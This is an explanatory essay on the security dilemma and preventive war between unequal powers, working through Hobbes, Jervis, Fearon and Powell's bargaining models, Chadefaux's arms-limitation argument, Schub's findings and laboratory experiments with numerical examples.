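# Power Asymmetry and the Security Dilemma: Preventive Attack, Deterrence and the Choices of the Weaker Side

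## The security dilemma and what changes when one side is far stronger

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other less safe, so both may end up worse off. A country that builds warships to protect its trade can also use them to cut off its neighbour's trade. The neighbour cannot be sure what the ships are for, so it builds warships too. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how states that want only to be left alone can end up in arms races and wars.

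Accounts of the security dilemma usually start with two states of similar strength, but in many real conflicts one side is far stronger. The stronger side may consider attacking before the weaker one grows dangerous, and the weaker side has to act knowing this. Here, the "stronger" side is the one more likely to win a war at the moment described, and which side that is can change.

### Origins of the idea

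The German scholar John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He began with groups that live alongside one another with no authority above them, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to prevent this. Its new power makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. This can happen even if no group wants conquest. Herz thought the pattern was as old as human society and saw the atomic standoff of his day as its extreme case.

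The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view in the same year, in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. He argued that people in wartime see only the enemy's sins, but that much later historians often find that each side was half right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield argued in a 1951 book that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion.

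The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is more severe for some states than for others. Given such a gloomy picture, he asked in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), "why are we not all dead?" Much of his answer concerns vulnerability, meaning how badly a state suffers if it holds back and the other does not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and Austria lived under the same anarchy, but only Austria felt the dilemma acutely. Britain was surrounded by sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of smaller neighbours.

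Fear of this sort can lead to two kinds of first attack. A side makes a preventive attack when it expects its target to be more dangerous later, and a pre-emptive attack when it believes the other side is about to attack. A familiar example of a preventive attack is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, which it carried out because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to build nuclear weapons. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is a familiar example of a pre-emptive one. Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders feared an attack, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have launched one. Reassurance that no attack is imminent might remove the motive for a pre-emptive attack, but not for a preventive one.

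### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of the dilemma. In both, each side chooses whether to hold back or attack without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is side A's payoff and the second is side B's, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B attacks |
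|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference between the two games is that the 3s and 4s are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to attack a rival that holds back. Whatever B does, A gets one point more by attacking, so A attacks even if it trusts B completely, and B reasons the same way. In the assurance game, each side likes mutual peace best. Jervis illustrates it with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if they stay at their posts, but any one of them can spoil the hunt by running after a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will still take the rabbit.

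Treating the payoffs as amounts shows how much doubt it takes to make attacking the better choice for A. Let q be the chance that B holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q + 1(1 − q) to A, and attacking is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should hold back if q is above one half. If being caught off guard means ruin, and the 1 is replaced with −5, A should hold back only if q is above seven eighths. This illustrates Jervis's point about vulnerability. A side that a surprise attack would destroy needs to be nearly certain that the other side will hold back before trusting it, even when it wants only peace.

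The remedy depends on which game the parties are in. Believable evidence of peaceful intent is enough in the assurance game, or stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once it is useless, and the payoffs themselves have to change. Repetition can help, since, as Jervis notes, a prisoner's dilemma that goes on indefinitely can be analysed in much the same terms as the stag hunt. Governments can also misread the game they are in. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which recommended building after weighing what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither would build.

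Unequal sides may rank the outcomes differently. A stronger side that expects to profit from attacking may have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, while a weaker side with little hope of conquest has those of the assurance game. The stronger side then attacks whatever it expects the other to do, and the weaker side fights because holding back would be worse. Each gets its second-worst outcome (2), even though only the stronger side prefers attacking to mutual peace.

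### Hobbes on equality and fear

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that fear alone can drive people to strike first, and he based the argument on equality. People differ in strength, he wrote, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. Because their abilities are equal, they have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Whoever plants a good field must expect others to come in force and take it, along with his liberty or his life, and the invader then faces the same danger from the next one.

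Hobbes called the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thought the most reasonable protection against it was "anticipation", which meant mastering others by force or trickery until one sees no other power great enough to be a danger. Because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, those who would happily live within modest limits must also expand, as they could not survive for long by defence alone. Hobbes lists gain, safety and reputation as the three causes of quarrel, and the second is an early form of the security dilemma.

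Hobbes counts people as equals if each can kill the other. In this sense, a party with ten times another's strength is still its equal as long as the weaker party can kill it, with a knife or with the help of allies. They stop being equal only when the weaker side can no longer do fatal harm. The stronger side then sees no power great enough to endanger it, which is the point at which anticipation is supposed to stop. Present danger gives it no reason to attack, though gain and reputation still might. The weaker side is worse off than under equality, because it has more to fear and striking first does not make it safer if it cannot win.

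Fear of the future remains, however, as Hobbes recognized. In an earlier work, *De Cive*, he argued that a conqueror may rightly compel the conquered, or the strong the weak, to guarantee their future obedience on pain of death, as a healthy man may compel a sick one or an adult a child. He reasoned that it is safer to use the present advantage than to let the others grow strong and then try to regain control "by doubtfull fight". He thought nothing more absurd than to release a weak opponent and so make him both strong and an enemy. This is the logic of preventive attack, although Hobbes recommends subjection, with death for those who refuse it. The weak have their own reason to accept subjection, which is fear. A later chapter of *Leviathan* describes states that arise when people submit to the person they are afraid of.

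Jervis doubted that a state's superior strength reassures anyone but that state. A state that becomes invulnerable by outgrowing the rest can exploit them from a secure base, and the others hold few "hostages for its good behavior", so they grow apprehensive and arm. He thought the best case was a passive kind of safety, in which a state can survive being cheated but would still lose heavily if cooperation broke down.

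The two sides also see a military lead differently. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany's colonies and sea trade were at the mercy of the British navy, as the Germans knew very well.

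### The bargain that both sides prefer to war

Obedience in exchange for life is a harsh bargain. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fail to reach a bargain, and showed that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlements to a risky and costly fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a compact version of the model with a single round of bargaining.

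Let everything in dispute be worth 1. If war comes, the weaker side wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise the stronger side does. Fighting destroys a share d of the value. On average, then, war is worth p(1 − d) to the weaker side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the stronger. In peace they divide the whole, with x for the weaker side and 1 − x for the stronger. The weaker side prefers peace if x is more than p(1 − d). The stronger prefers it if 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), and rearranging that gives an upper limit for x. Both prefer peace when

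p(1 − d) < x < p(1 − d) + d.

If a weaker side has a one in ten chance of winning (p = 0.1) and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), war is worth 0.08 to the weaker side and 0.72 to the stronger. Because fighting destroys the remaining 0.2, any division that gives the weaker side between 0.08 and 0.28 is better for both sides than war.

Even a very weak side can offer a settlement that its opponent prefers to war. If the weaker side has no chance of winning (p = 0) and d = 0.2, the stronger side would still rather leave it anything up to 0.2 than fight for it. This protection comes only from the cost of war, and it is limited. If the weaker side currently holds half of the disputed value, its opponent prefers war, because war is worth 0.72 to the opponent and the current division only 0.5. The weaker side must then give up at least 0.22 to avoid war. If the stronger side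 can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer 0.08, which is what war is worth to the weaker side, and keep everything saved by not fighting.

The width of the range is d, so cheaper war means less room.

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Least the weaker side accepts | Most the stronger side concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.280 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.190 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
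| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.109 |

*The bargaining range when the weaker side's chance of winning is p = 0.1.*

As d falls to zero, the range shrinks to a single point, p. When the sides are very unequal, the stronger side's expected loss accounts for nearly all of the range's width. Only the winner loses anything to the destruction, and here the stronger side wins nine times in ten, so it bears 0.18 of the expected loss of 0.20 and the weaker side bears 0.02. If the stronger side could win without damaging the prize, while a victory for the weaker side stayed as destructive as before, the range would shrink to 0.08–0.10.

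In the model, even a narrow range is enough for a deal, so it does not cause war by itself, but it leaves less room for error. Suppose the stronger side puts the weaker side's chance of winning at 0.10 and the weaker side puts it at 0.15. With d = 0.2, the weaker side insists on at least 0.12 and the stronger will concede up to 0.28, so they can settle. With d = 0.01, the weaker side insists on at least 0.1485 and the stronger will concede no more than 0.109, so the same small disagreement rules out every settlement.

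### Why the bargain can still fail

Powell accepts disagreement of this kind as one of two broad explanations of war. A side that does not know its opponent's strength or resolve may offer too little to prevent a war. But Powell doubts that this explains every war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, and the two sides generally know each other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting.

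The approach of war in 1939 also fits poorly with the one-round model, in which a satisfied state that knows what its rival would accept always prefers to concede it, however large the concession. Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East.

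Powell's other explanation is the commitment problem. A bargain better for both sides than war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it, and nothing can hold that side to its word. He illustrates this with a prize that cannot be divided. The two sides could draw lots for it at the same odds as war. With the numbers above, the weaker side's expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.1 and the stronger side's from 0.72 to 0.9, so both should agree to the draw. But if the weaker side wins, the stronger side has nothing, and war would still be worth 0.72 to it. Unless something binds it to the result, it will fight, and the weaker side can foresee this before the draw. Hobbes had made the same point about contracts in general. He wrote that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word" and that promises bind only through fear of the consequences of breaking them.

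A fixed division inside the range needs no such promise, because neither side gains by fighting as long as p and d stay the same. Powell, building on Fearon, names three situations in which that condition fails: one side expects to grow stronger, striking first gives an advantage, or the thing conceded is itself a source of military power, as Czechoslovakia was in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights were in the war of 1967.

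## Attacking before a weaker rival grows

When both sides expect the weaker one to grow, the division they agree on today will not last, because the weaker side will be able to demand more later. Fearon showed that this prospect alone can make war the better choice for the side that is now stronger, even if both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly and neither wants war for its own sake. Powell later showed how to derive the result in only a few steps.

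### When attacking pays

The two sides now bargain over a series of periods instead of once, and in each period they divide something worth 1. A unit received in the next period is worth δ today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. The total value in dispute, over this period and all later ones, is therefore 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 20 when δ = 0.95.

War works as in the one-round model, except that its outcome is permanent and the loss of the share d recurs in every period. The weaker side's chance of winning is p if war comes now. From the next period on, it is higher by Δ, the power shift, and stays at p + Δ. To the stronger side, attacking at once is worth

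(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

Suppose it waits instead. The best it can hope for in the first period is 1, if the weaker side hands over everything. From the second period on, the weaker side could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period by fighting, on average, so it accepts no less than that. The stronger side keeps at most the remainder, and peace is worth at most

1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

The stronger side attacks if war is worth more to it than the best possible peace. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

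(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d.

For very patient parties, with δ close to 1, p drops out and the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is the extra amount the weaker side could claim in each period after the shift, and the right side is the amount war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value (d = 0.2), attacking is worthwhile only if the weaker side's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 0.25.

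| Share destroyed by war (d) | Shift above which the stronger side attacks (Δ) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | 0.429 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 |

*Thresholds for very patient parties.*

A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so if war destroys half of the value or more, no shift is large enough.

Suppose instead that the two sides are very unequal. The weaker side has a one in twenty chance of winning (p = 0.05), war destroys a tenth of the value (d = 0.1), and the discount factor δ is 0.95. War now is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 20 = 17.1 to the stronger side. If the weaker side's chance is about to rise by 0.4, to 0.45, it will insist on at least 0.405 per period from then on. The stronger side can then get 1 in the first period and at most 0.595 in each later one. This is worth 12.3 in total, less than war, so it attacks. If the rise is only 0.1, the stronger side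 can keep up to 0.865 in each later period. Peace is then worth up to 17.4, slightly more than war, and a settlement is possible. In this example, the stronger side attacks if the rise is more than about 0.12.

In the first of these cases, the weaker side would still be more likely to lose a war after growing. Its growth could provoke an attack anyway, because any rise in its chance of winning increases what its rival would have to concede to keep the peace.

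In this model, patience makes the stronger side more willing to attack, because a party that cares about the future has more to lose from the shift. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience instead encourages cooperation, because a party that cheats now may lose cooperation later. A stronger side facing the rise of 0.4 attacks only if its δ is above about 0.36. Below that, it prefers to take what it can get in the first period.

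Powell's threshold also assumes the best case for peace, in which the stronger side keeps everything saved by not fighting. In Fearon's original model the weaker, rising side makes the offers and keeps the savings itself. War there also has a single cost, c, to the stronger side instead of destroying a share of every period's value, and the stronger side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the weaker side's chances of winning before and after the shift. Who makes the offers matters a great deal. If the weaker side sets the terms in the worked example, it will leave its rival only what war would be worth after the shift. With a rise of 0.1, that is 0.765 per period instead of 0.865, so peace is worth 15.5 and the stronger side attacks after all. A rise of 0.01 would be enough. Shifts above Powell's threshold rule out peace whoever sets the terms, while smaller ones can still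 lead to war if the stronger side expects its rival to bargain hard later.

### Why promises of later concessions fail

The war over the rise of 0.4 in the weaker side's chance of winning leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful split could. Peace would give them 20 to share, while war leaves 18, of which the weaker side can expect only 0.9. If the weaker side took 0.1 in every period of peace, it would get 2 in total and the stronger side 18, so both would be better off than after a war. But once the weaker side's chance of winning has risen to 0.45, it could expect 0.405 per period by fighting. It would then have reason to demand more than 0.1, whatever it had promised, and the stronger side can foresee this.

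Concessions in advance do not work either. To make waiting worthwhile for the stronger side, the weaker side would have to hand over about 5.8 in the first period, but only 1 is available.

Powell's general rule compares the growth, from one period to the next, in what the weaker side can secure by force with the surplus, meaning everything the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 2. With the rise of 0.4, the value of war to the weaker side grows from 0.9 to 8.1, or 7.7 after discounting. No division of the surplus can make up for that increase of 6.8. With the rise of 0.1, the increase is about 1.7, which the surplus covers. Powell finds that the same comparison applies in models of coups and long civil wars, where the rivals are factions within one country, and to politicians who make a policy hard to reverse because they expect their opponents to win office.

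The stronger side may attack even when it does not fear being attacked. According to Fearon, it attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. In his example, the Gulf War of 1991, an Iraq that had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Unlike in a typical security dilemma, the two sides know each other's motives, so there is no mistaken belief for reassurance to correct. The weaker side may sincerely want peace and still press for more when it can.

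Fearon adds that the stronger side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, the weaker side would gain nothing by making them, and the stronger side would have no reason to attack now. But when the weaker side makes those demands, the stronger side will do better by giving way than by fighting, and the weaker side knows this.

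### Limiting growth instead

If promises about future demands are worthless, the weaker side could instead offer to stay weak. It could abandon an arms programme or pull troops back from a border, giving up the means of exploiting its later advantage. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why rising states do not do this.

In the worked example, the weaker side would gain a good deal if it could cap its rise at 0.1 instead of 0.4. The stronger side would then prefer peace, provided it got everything in the first period and 0.865 in each later one. The weaker side would receive 0.135 in each later period, worth about 2.6 in all, which is nearly three times the 0.9 it can expect from the war that its full growth would provoke.

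Chadefaux proved a general version of this in a model with two periods. Each offer divides both a territory and a stock of military resources, and a side's share of the resources determines its chance of winning a war. Every equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side could improve on by changing only its own) is peaceful, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. The weaker side gives up the strength that would make breaking a promise profitable, so peace does not depend on its keeping one.

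Fearon had already suggested that rivals could avoid war by bargaining over power itself, citing the European custom of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. Chadefaux points to demilitarized zones and to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. If he is right, a power shift is never enough to cause war. Something must also prevent the sides from bargaining over power, or make them lose too much by doing so.

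Chadefaux names several obstacles. A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour may leave itself open to another, and a government that gives up weapons may not survive in office. A third obstacle is what he calls fungibility. In his basic model, military resources have no use except in war, but much of a state's real strength comes from things its people want for other reasons, such as land and industry. A country can scrap a missile without becoming poorer, whereas halting its economic growth would be a large sacrifice even if it kept the peace. Bargains over such things can also break down if one side values the future more than the other does.

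The theorem therefore applies best when the threat comes from a weapon or a troop position, which the weaker side can give up with little loss while its rival watches. It is much less reassuring when the threat comes from general growth. The weaker side may also be able to choose whether to start growing at all. *When do power shifts lead to war* concludes that peace then always prevails if its rivals can see the choice perfectly.

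### Slow and uncertain shifts

Krainin, a researcher then at the University of Mannheim, found that even slow shifts in power can be enough to cause a preventive war if they persist. Powell's rule compares one period with the next, so it may understate the danger to a weaker side that grows slowly.

Extending the worked example shows why. If the rise of 0.4 comes in four steps of 0.1, each is below the dividing line of 0.12. Without attacking, the stronger side can at best get everything for four periods and then 0.595 in each later period. This is worth 13.4, more than the 12.3 it could expect from a sudden shift but far less than the 17.1 it can get by attacking now. The weaker side could buy off an attack over any one of these steps if its growth were going to stop there, but it cannot make up for all four, because the stronger side takes the whole decline into account. Steps as small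 as 0.02 are just enough to cause war if they continue for seventeen periods. Steps of 0.01 never cause war, however long they continue, because the losses come too late to matter much at δ = 0.95.

The weaker side's total growth matters, and so does how soon most of it happens. Growing slowly helps the weaker side only if the growth is slow compared with the rate at which its rival discounts the future.

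The stronger side may also be unsure whether the shift will happen. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) analyses a model in which the most dangerous shifts are less probable but more extreme. It also finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, even though more expensive borrowing also directly affects the cost of fighting. The article's historical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, covers interest rates but not the danger of improbable shifts.

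### What a very unequal start adds

In the basic model, the starting balance hardly matters. For patient parties, p drops out of the condition, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.25 is as dangerous as one from 0.45 to 0.65. With δ = 0.95 and d = 0.1, the smallest shift that leads to war is about 0.12 for a side that starts at 0.05 and 0.14 for one that starts at 0.5.

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argued that this leaves out two facts about war. A state usually loses less fighting a weak opponent than a strong one, and the outcome is more certain. Accounting for either fact makes the starting balance of power matter.

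Powell's condition implies that the less a war would destroy, the smaller the shift in power needed to make the stronger side attack. If war with a near-equal would destroy 0.3 of the value, a patient stronger side attacks only over a shift of more than 0.43. If war with a much weaker opponent would destroy 0.05, a shift of 0.053 is enough. Because its weakness makes war less destructive, the much weaker opponent can grow far less before its rival prefers war.

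A risk-averse state would accept a somewhat smaller but certain payoff over a gamble, so the uncertainty of a war affects its decision to attack. Schub measures this uncertainty by the variance of the war's outcome, p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning. The variance is 0.25 when the chances are even and 0.0475 when the weaker side has a one in twenty chance. War between equals is therefore the most uncertain, and a risk-averse state will tolerate a larger adverse shift in power before starting one. When the opponent is much weaker, there is little risk to deter the state from attacking.

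Schub concludes that the risk of war is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state. This goes against a long-standing view that war is most likely when a rising state draws level with the leading one and overtakes it. On his account, rivals that are nearly equal in power can undergo fairly large shifts in the balance between them without going to war.

In an earlier poster version of the work, Schub tested the idea on 113 cases involving a rival's nuclear programme and 16 involving shifts among major powers. In each case, one state could expect a rival to gain strength. He measured the starting balance by military spending and estimated how it affected the chance that the declining state would start a preventive conflict. His model allowed for factors such as whether the two states shared a border and how they were governed.

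To show the size of the effect, he compared a pair near parity, Egypt and Iraq in 1976–2002, with a very unequal one, the United States and Iraq in 1987–2000. The stronger state's share of the pair's military spending was 0.98 in the unequal case, and the corresponding figure for Egypt and Iraq was 0.44. Moving from the Egypt–Iraq balance to the US–Iraq balance raised the estimated probability of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%. The 2017 article, which focuses on nuclear programmes, reports strong support for the same conclusion.

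These results fit the theory, but they cannot separate its two parts, since a war against a very weak opponent is both less damaging to the attacker and more certain to be won. Schub also points out that expected power shifts do not occur at random. If most weak states give up their nuclear ambitions when a much stronger rival threatens them, those that carry on may be unusually determined or hostile, and either trait could make conflict more likely.

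### Tests of the basic prediction

The theory is about leaders' expectations, which historical data seldom record. Actual changes in power are a poor substitute, because a successful preventive attack stops the expected change from happening. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) instead built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and tested whether the forecasts helped explain who started wars. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war was higher, the other state in the pair was more likely to start one against it. The direction of this relationship fits Fearon's argument, though the model's forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

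Researchers can control the shift in power in a laboratory. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students at Nanjing Audit University play a two-stage version of the bargaining game. One player starts out strong and declines, while the other starts weak and rises. In each stage, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight ends the game, and the winner takes all 20 tokens, but each player loses 5. The rising player can never start a fight, so the declining player only has to fear a worse bargain, not an attack.

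In the main version, the declining player wins a fight with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first stage is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has little reason to offer anything in the second, so in theory the declining player always fights. If the first-stage probability is 0.7 instead, fighting is worth 9 tokens, an offer of 9 is enough to prevent it, and in theory nobody fights.

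| Version of the game | Fights in the first stage, in theory | Fights in the first stage, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | always | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift (0.7 to 0.3) | never | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | never | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | always | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | always | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | never | 26.8% |
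| Fighting costs 1 token each | always | 71.8% |

*Results reported by Abbink and colleagues.*

A larger shift in power and a lower cost of war each led to more fighting, and a binding promise led to less. The results did not divide sharply into certain war and certain peace. The declining players held back in over two fifths of the games where they should have fought, and fought in about two fifths of those where a good enough offer was possible. The small difference in payoffs may be part of the reason. A sure 10 tokens is attractive next to a gamble worth 11 on average, and it also looks like a fair half of the 20 tokens in the two stages.

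The players' behaviour in the second stage supports Fearon's account of why promises fail. In the main version, rising players who reached it offered an average of only 0.47 tokens out of 10. Before the first stage, rising players had also made non-binding announcements of what they planned to offer in the second, but these had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought.

Binding promises helped less than they should have because the rising players often promised too little. A total of 11 tokens over the two stages should have been enough to prevent a fight, but the rising players offered less than that in 42.2% of cases. The declining players fought 59.8% of the time after these lower offers, compared with 31.8% when the total was 11 or more. Binding promises raised the declining players' average payoff from 10.2 tokens to 11.8 but did not raise the rising players' average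 payoff.

Messages cut the fighting by about half, which is hard to explain within the model because messages cannot bind anyone and the players already knew all the odds and payoffs. Abbink and colleagues found that many pairs used the messages to agree on an equal split, either all 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. A shared idea of fairness may sustain a bargain that self-interest alone would not. It is uncertain how far this applies to states, which have far more at stake than students who earned about ten dollars for an hour's play.

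The cost of fighting made the largest difference. When fighting cost each player 9 tokens, fighting at once was worth only 7 tokens to the declining player, and the rising player could easily offer more. Declining players who were offered all 10 tokens fought only 7.8% of the time, and in the later rounds the fighting almost stopped. When fighting cost each player 1 token, 65.2% fought despite the same offer.

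## Guarding against, eliminating or sparing a weak rival

In the wars described so far, the stronger side attacks because it expects its rival to grow. Powell also describes how war can occur without such growth. A stronger side may be able to deter its rival indefinitely and still attack, because spending on deterrence in every period costs more than a single war that removes the threat.

### The price of permanent deterrence

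Most bargaining models of war count the cost of fighting but treat arms as free. Powell puts the cost of arms back in. Suppose the two sides' joint resources yield 1 in each period, of which the stronger side spends s on arms and the weaker side w. While peace lasts, they have 1 − s − w left to consume between them. If they fight, one side eliminates the other, takes over its resources and has no further need of arms, so the winner consumes 1 − d in every later period. For very patient parties, at least one side prefers war if

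d < s + w + a(1 − d).

Here a is the advantage of attacking, which is a side's chance of winning when it arms for war and attacks minus its chance when the other side does so. If there is no such advantage, the last term disappears, and at least one side prefers war whenever war would destroy less than the two sides spend on arms. For example, if arms take 6% and 4% of joint resources, the limit is 10%. An advantage in attacking raises that limit.

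| Advantage of attacking (a) | At least one side prefers war if d is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.143 |
| 0.10 | 0.182 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 |

*Limits for very patient parties whose arms take 10% of joint resources.*

The condition does not determine which side will attack. Suppose the stronger side owns 0.85 of the joint resources and the weaker side 0.15, the weaker side has a one in ten chance of winning whoever attacks, and war would destroy 0.05 of the total. After spending on arms, the stronger side consumes 0.79 per period in peace and the weaker side 0.11. War is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the stronger side and 0.095 to the weaker. The stronger side therefore attacks, even though the weaker side prefers peace.

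The weaker side cannot prevent this war by making a transfer to the stronger side, because it would have to give up at least 0.065 per period and would do better to fight than give up more than 0.015. If war destroyed 0.11 instead, the stronger side would still prefer war to the existing division, but only by 0.011, and the weaker side would be willing to give up as much as 0.021 to avoid fighting. So when war destroys less than 10%, no transfer between the sides can keep the peace as long as both keep spending as much on arms.

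Disarmament could leave the two sides the whole 1 to share, which is more than the 0.95 that war leaves. But a side that disarmed would give the other a reason to rearm and attack, which is why Powell classes this as a commitment problem too. The weaker side can prevent a war over a power shift by promising to stop growing, but that promise does nothing here because the weaker side isn't growing.

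Powell's example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack by being ready at any moment to inflict greater losses than it would suffer. He worried about having to stay ready indefinitely. The cost, he wrote, would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment it could find.

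The mechanism explains only part of the letter. If only the cost of deterrence mattered, it would be best to attack at once, since each year of waiting means another year of paying for arms. Eisenhower's concern with finding the right moment suggests that he was also thinking about how the balance would change as the Soviet arsenal grew.

Eisenhower did not start the war either. At a press conference in August 1954 he dismissed preventive war as ridiculous and unthinkable, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*, and said there would be no war if the free world built defences that a Communist assault could not break. A president would probably say this in public whatever he thought in private, but Eisenhower's policy was consistent with it. In October 1953 his administration had adopted a strategy for meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening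 the American economy. It relied heavily on nuclear weapons, which cost less than large armies. In the model's terms, he chose to reduce s.

War would also probably have been too destructive to meet Powell's condition. The United States spent roughly 14% of its national output on its military in 1953. If arms took a similar share of the two superpowers' joint resources, and neither gained by attacking, a war would have met the condition only if it destroyed less than about 14% of those resources. It is hard to believe that a war would have destroyed so little when Soviet armies could have carried it into Western Europe.

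### Ruling, disarming or killing the loser

In Powell's model, the winner eliminates its rival and keeps the rival's resources, except for the share that war destroys. Real victors can seldom do both. A victor that wants the labour of the defeated must leave them alive and then guard against them. A garrison that costs 0.04 per period would lower the limit in the first row of the table from 0.10 to 0.06, because the victor would no longer save the whole cost of arms.

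Disarming the loser without occupying its country takes fewer resources, but the disarmament lasts only as long as the victor is willing to enforce it. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. Germany openly brought back conscription in 1935, and none of the victors went to war to stop it.

A victor who kills the defeated no longer has to guard them but loses whatever they would have produced. Whether killing or ruling them is better for the victor depends heavily on the chance of a revolt. Suppose a victor with no rival left can expect 1 per period, and ruling the defeated would add 0.03 after the cost of guards, but the victor would lose everything in a successful revolt. With δ = 0.95, ruling them is better only if the chance of a successful revolt is below about one in 630 per period. The victor would be risking a position worth 20 to gain an extra 0.03 per period,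 so even a small risk can outweigh the gain.

Extreme weakness can therefore protect the defeated. If they could never revolt successfully, the victor would gain by sparing them as long as they produced more than the resources used to guard them. They are in greater danger if the victor can kill them now but they could one day become a threat.

This calculation leaves out much of what restrains a victor, including morality. It also covers only the threat from the people just beaten, although most rulers expect other challengers later.

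### The precedent for one's own defeat

*The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2015) models a ruler who has just defeated a rival for the throne and must decide whether to execute him. A rival who survives will try again in the next period, so executing him gives the ruler a respite. But the ruler may later lose to someone else, who will look at his record and may be too frightened of a known killer to let him live. In equilibrium, the decision to execute a fallen ruler therefore depends on whether he had executed others.

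A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how this restraint works. A ruler gets a payoff of 1 for each period in power and 0 for each period out of power. If he spares a defeated rival, the rival challenges him again every period and wins with probability q. A ruler who has always spared his rivals can expect to be spared when he is overthrown, and he then becomes the challenger. A ruler who executes a rival gets one period without a contest. After that a new challenger appears, who also wins with probability q, and whoever overthrows the ruler will kill him. Sparing later rivals would not change that, so he executes them too.

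| Challenger's chance of winning (q) | Value of sparing | Value of killing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| 0.05 | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| 0.10 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.30 | 10.8 | 5.3 |

*Value to a ruler who has just won, with δ = 0.95.*

Sparing is worth more if q is above (1 − δ)/δ², which is about 0.055 here. A ruler with a good chance of being overthrown gains a lot from a custom of mercy, while a secure ruler gains little and so takes the quiet period. A more patient ruler has more reason to show mercy in this example, because he gives more weight to the day when he himself will be at someone's mercy.

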